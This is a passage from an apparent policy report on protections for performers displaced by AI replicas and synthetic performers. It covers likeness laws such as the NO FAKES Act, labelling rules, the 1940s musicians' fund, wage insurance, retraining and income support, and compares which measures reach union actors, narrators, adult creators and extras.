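S&P Global (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it without a formal vote, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected that it might restrict satire and other free speech, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The text exempts satire and parody made in the public interest, so the dispute is about whether the exemption is clear enough. The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote before the bill lapses at the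 end of this Congress in early January 2027. The bill would block future state laws on replicas, according to Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, so a state that wanted stronger protection would have to act first.

Adult performers would gain more from the bill than many other people would, because its exemptions for news, satire and documentaries don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a summary by the adult industry's trade association, explains that a company would need written permission to run an AI companion based on a real person. Platforms could owe up to $25,000 for each work if they followed the bill's takedown rules, and up to $750,000 if they didn't.

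But existing contracts would stay in force, so an adult performer who signed away rights to "any technology" twenty years ago would still have to argue in court about what those words cover.

Cruz pointed out that his Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing real or generated sexual images without consent, had already passed. It requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is the closest existing remedy for the sex workers who told AlgorithmWatch that fakes had made them afraid to advertise, but it doesn't affect generated characters that compete with them for subscribers.

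### Why likeness laws don't stop synthetic performers

Likeness laws protect only people whose likeness somebody has copied. The Senate bill covers a replica only if it is "readily identifiable" as an individual's voice or appearance, and a later draft, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), keeps that definition. If a production needs 30 diners for a restaurant scene and reuses scans of 30 extras without permission, each extra could sue. If it instead generates 30 faces that match nobody, the extras lose the same day's work but have no claim.

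Stronger likeness rights might speed up the move to synthetic performers. If they make a replica cost as much as the actor, an invented character becomes the cheaper choice for any part that doesn't need a known face. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic performers differ very little in what they can do. This is why the union made producers compare a synthetic performer with a replica as well as with a live actor, which likeness law does not require.

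One way to close the gap would be to pay the people whose recordings trained the system, but the payments would be tiny if the law required equal shares. If a producer paid $1,283 for a day's use of a synthetic actor and the system had learned from 10,000 people, each would get about 13 cents. Paying into a common fund makes more sense at that scale, but then someone has to decide who may draw on it.

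Likeness law is still worth having because it protects well-known performers, whose faces and voices are the reason people buy, and gives narrators and adult creators a claim they can bring without a union. But legislators should not present it as a response to the loss of ordinary jobs.

### Labels and support for human-made work

Labels help performers only if customers prefer human work and can't otherwise recognise it. New York now requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law covers characters that resemble no identifiable person, which likeness laws miss. But it exempts audio advertisements, where many voice performers work, and its penalties are small compared with the savings on a national campaign.

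China has gone further, with discouraging results. Since September 2025 it has required visible labels on realistic AI-generated material and hidden labels in the file. AI-generated series still came to dominate new micro-dramas, largely after the labels became compulsory. Some platforms may have applied the rules loosely, and audiences might have switched even faster without labels. But the labels didn't keep human casts in work, because most viewers were watching free series for the plot.

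In November 2026 the National Radio and Television Administration, China's broadcasting regulator, restated its support for live-action micro-dramas. Jiang reports that the regulator told platforms to have people review all content in full before release, and promised to act against unauthorised use of people's faces and voices. An official added that AI should remain a tool, with people at the centre of creative work.

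Human review won't make AI series much more expensive, because checking a two-hour title once would cost two hours of one person's pay. If all 122,000 AI titles from the first quarter ran that long, checking them would take 244,000 hours, the work of about 490 people employed full time for the quarter.

Action against unauthorised copying has more force. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies used an AI copy of her voice without her consent. Zhang Peng, the cultural researcher, told Jiang that the industry also needs rules on what a licence covers, how long it lasts and how the parties share revenue. Such rules would have helped Dai, who couldn't get a director to discuss terms, but they wouldn't help an extra replaced by an invented face.

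Money for live production would reach extras, but it would be an expensive way to replace actors' income. One company's cast gets only about 3% to 7% of the sum that the platform Hongguo guarantees for a live-action series. A government that subsidised shoots on this model would, however, support the whole trade, including crews who have also lost work. American states face a similar choice with their film tax credits, which they could make conditional on hiring human casts.

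### The musicians' fund of the 1940s

American musicians once forced the recording industry to pay for displacing live performers. By the early 1940s, records, jukeboxes and radio had replaced many live bands, so the musicians who made records were helping to put other musicians out of work. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered members to stop recording from 1 August 1942.

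Record companies held out by releasing stockpiled recordings and by recording singers, who weren't in the union, with vocal groups instead of bands. Decca settled in September 1943. Although President Roosevelt had asked Petrillo to end the ban, it continued until RCA Victor and Columbia, the largest companies, settled in November 1944.

Under the settlement, companies paid the union a fixed sum for every record they sold, starting at a quarter of a cent for the cheapest. The union put the money into a fund that hired musicians to play free public concerts. The fund had collected several million dollars before the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second recording ban in 1948, the two sides moved the payments to a trust under an independent trustee, which still pays for free concerts.

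The fund did create paid work, and buyers of recorded music paid for it in tiny amounts. But it was an imprecise way to compensate displaced musicians, because it paid those who were hired for concerts, whether or not they had lost work. A musician who had lost a job at a radio station got nothing unless someone hired him. The recording musicians also objected that money earned by their performances went to others. In the 1950s those in Los Angeles rebelled against the union over this, and in 1958 they set up a rival one.

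Performers today would find it harder to win the same bargain. Petrillo had leverage because the companies needed musicians to make new records. SAG-AFTRA has some of that leverage over studios, and its 2026 contract forbids studios to use replicas during a strike wherever consent is required. But the union has almost no leverage over a company that makes only AI-generated series. A legislature would probably have to impose any levy on such companies, as a charge on synthetic recordings or on the platforms that sell them.

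The legislature would then have to decide who gets paid. *OnlyFans* (Atkins, 2026) cites an estimate that the company kept $1.6 billion of the $7.8 billion that customers spent, and that it has about five million creators. A 1% levy on the company's share would raise $16 million, or about $3 for each creator if divided equally. If the fund paid only the 2,000 creators with the largest proven losses, each would get $8,000.

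### Wage insurance, retraining and income support

Measures for all workers pay according to what happened to a worker's income or job, which avoids the cost of proving that AI was the cause. The best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition.

That programme included wage insurance, which makes up some of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could get half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $25,000 would get the full $10,000, a third of the $30,000 lost over that time.

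Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with people slightly too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. The programme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on other benefits. This is strong evidence, since a few months' difference in age should otherwise matter little. But the study covers older workers who had lost steady jobs, so the results might not apply to a 25-year-old who works as an extra.

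The evidence on retraining is more mixed. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the US Labor Department found that participants in the programme still earned less than similar workers after four years. But Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), which covered about 300,000 workers, found that those who got help earned around $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman used the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others, so luck partly decided who got help.

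Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who sign up for training may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't capture. A four-year study also counts the months of lost work during training but misses some of the later benefit. Even in Hyman's data, the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Performers also face a problem that factory workers in the 1990s didn't, because many of the jobs they might retrain for, such as editing, design or translation, are also exposed to AI.

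These programmes would also have missed most performers. Losing work to technology alone did not qualify anyone for Trade Adjustment Assistance, and workers usually qualified as a group from the same employer. A narrator who works for fifteen publishers has no such group. The government stopped approving new groups in July 2022, when the programme's authority lapsed.

France has special unemployment insurance that fits irregular work better. Performers and film crews can claim it between jobs if they have worked 507 hours in the past year. It would have protected a French equivalent of the Hengdian actor during an ordinary gap between shoots. But displacement reduces the hours that count towards eligibility, so an actor whose work falls from 600 hours a year to 400 would lose the benefit entirely.

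Britain supported self-employed people during the pandemic by paying them a share of their past profits, which the tax authority calculated from their returns. The scheme didn't require an employer and worked for any trade. It excluded newcomers who had no tax return and people who earned less than half their income from self-employment, including many performers with second jobs. A scheme for displaced workers could use the same records, drop the one-half rule, and pay anyone whose total income had fallen by, say, 30% from their three-year average.

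### Whom each measure reaches

The table applies the rules above to the four performers. "Copies only" means the measure helps against a replica but not against a synthetic performer.

| Measure | Union film actor | Non-union narrator | Adult creator | Extra in Hengdian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA contracts | Yes, on union productions | No | No | No |
| Likeness law | Copies only | Copies only | Copies only, and old contracts may still apply | Copies only, under Chinese law |
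| Labels | Visual advertisements in New York | No, since New York exempts audio | Little | Yes, but viewers kept watching |
| Public money for live production | Yes, if it brings shoots back | No | No | Yes, though little of it reaches the cast |
| Levy and fund | Probably, if a union helps to run it | Only if it includes non-members | Only if it counts adult work | No such fund |
| Wage insurance on the American model | Perhaps, with a steady payroll record | No | No | No |
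| Retraining | Yes, if it covers technology | Only if open to the self-employed | Only if open to the self-employed | Depends on local schemes |
| Unemployment insurance | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Support based on tax returns | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the income is on the returns | Only with a record of earnings |

The union actor has some claim under almost every measure, while the other three have few claims that would replace income. The actor also has the least measured loss, since the strong evidence of displacement comes from Hengdian. A legislator who consults only the best-organised performers will therefore tend to design help for people who already have some help.

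Adult creators need a separate check because a policy that relies on performers' unions may not reach them. SAG-AFTRA has no contract for adult films, so its rules on replicas and synthetic performers don't apply to adult studio scenes. The Adult Performance Artists Guild organises adult performers but has no industry-wide contract setting minimum pay. Creators who sell directly have no employer to bargain with. As Atkins points out, OnlyFans runs no studios, employs no performers and takes a fixed 20% of each sale. Creators could still press the company on its commission, account suspensions or rules on generated profiles, but American labour law gives independent contractors no right to make it negotiate.

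Measures that look open to everyone can also exclude adult creators. In 2020 the US Small Business Administration's rules excluded businesses that sold products or performances of a "prurient sexual nature" from its pandemic loans. A fund for displaced creative workers could exclude adult creators without mentioning sex, by requiring union membership, a screen credit or an agent's letter. The people drafting the fund's rules can check for this by filling in the application as each of the four performers would.

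Almost nothing in the table covers people who never got a first job. They have no replica to protect, no contract to enforce and no earlier income to insure. General unemployment assistance, paid training places or rules that keep small parts open to newcomers could reach them. The union's 2026 contract comes closest to such a rule because it calls for producers to justify using a synthetic performer in a human role, but this helps newcomers only if the producer then hires someone unknown.
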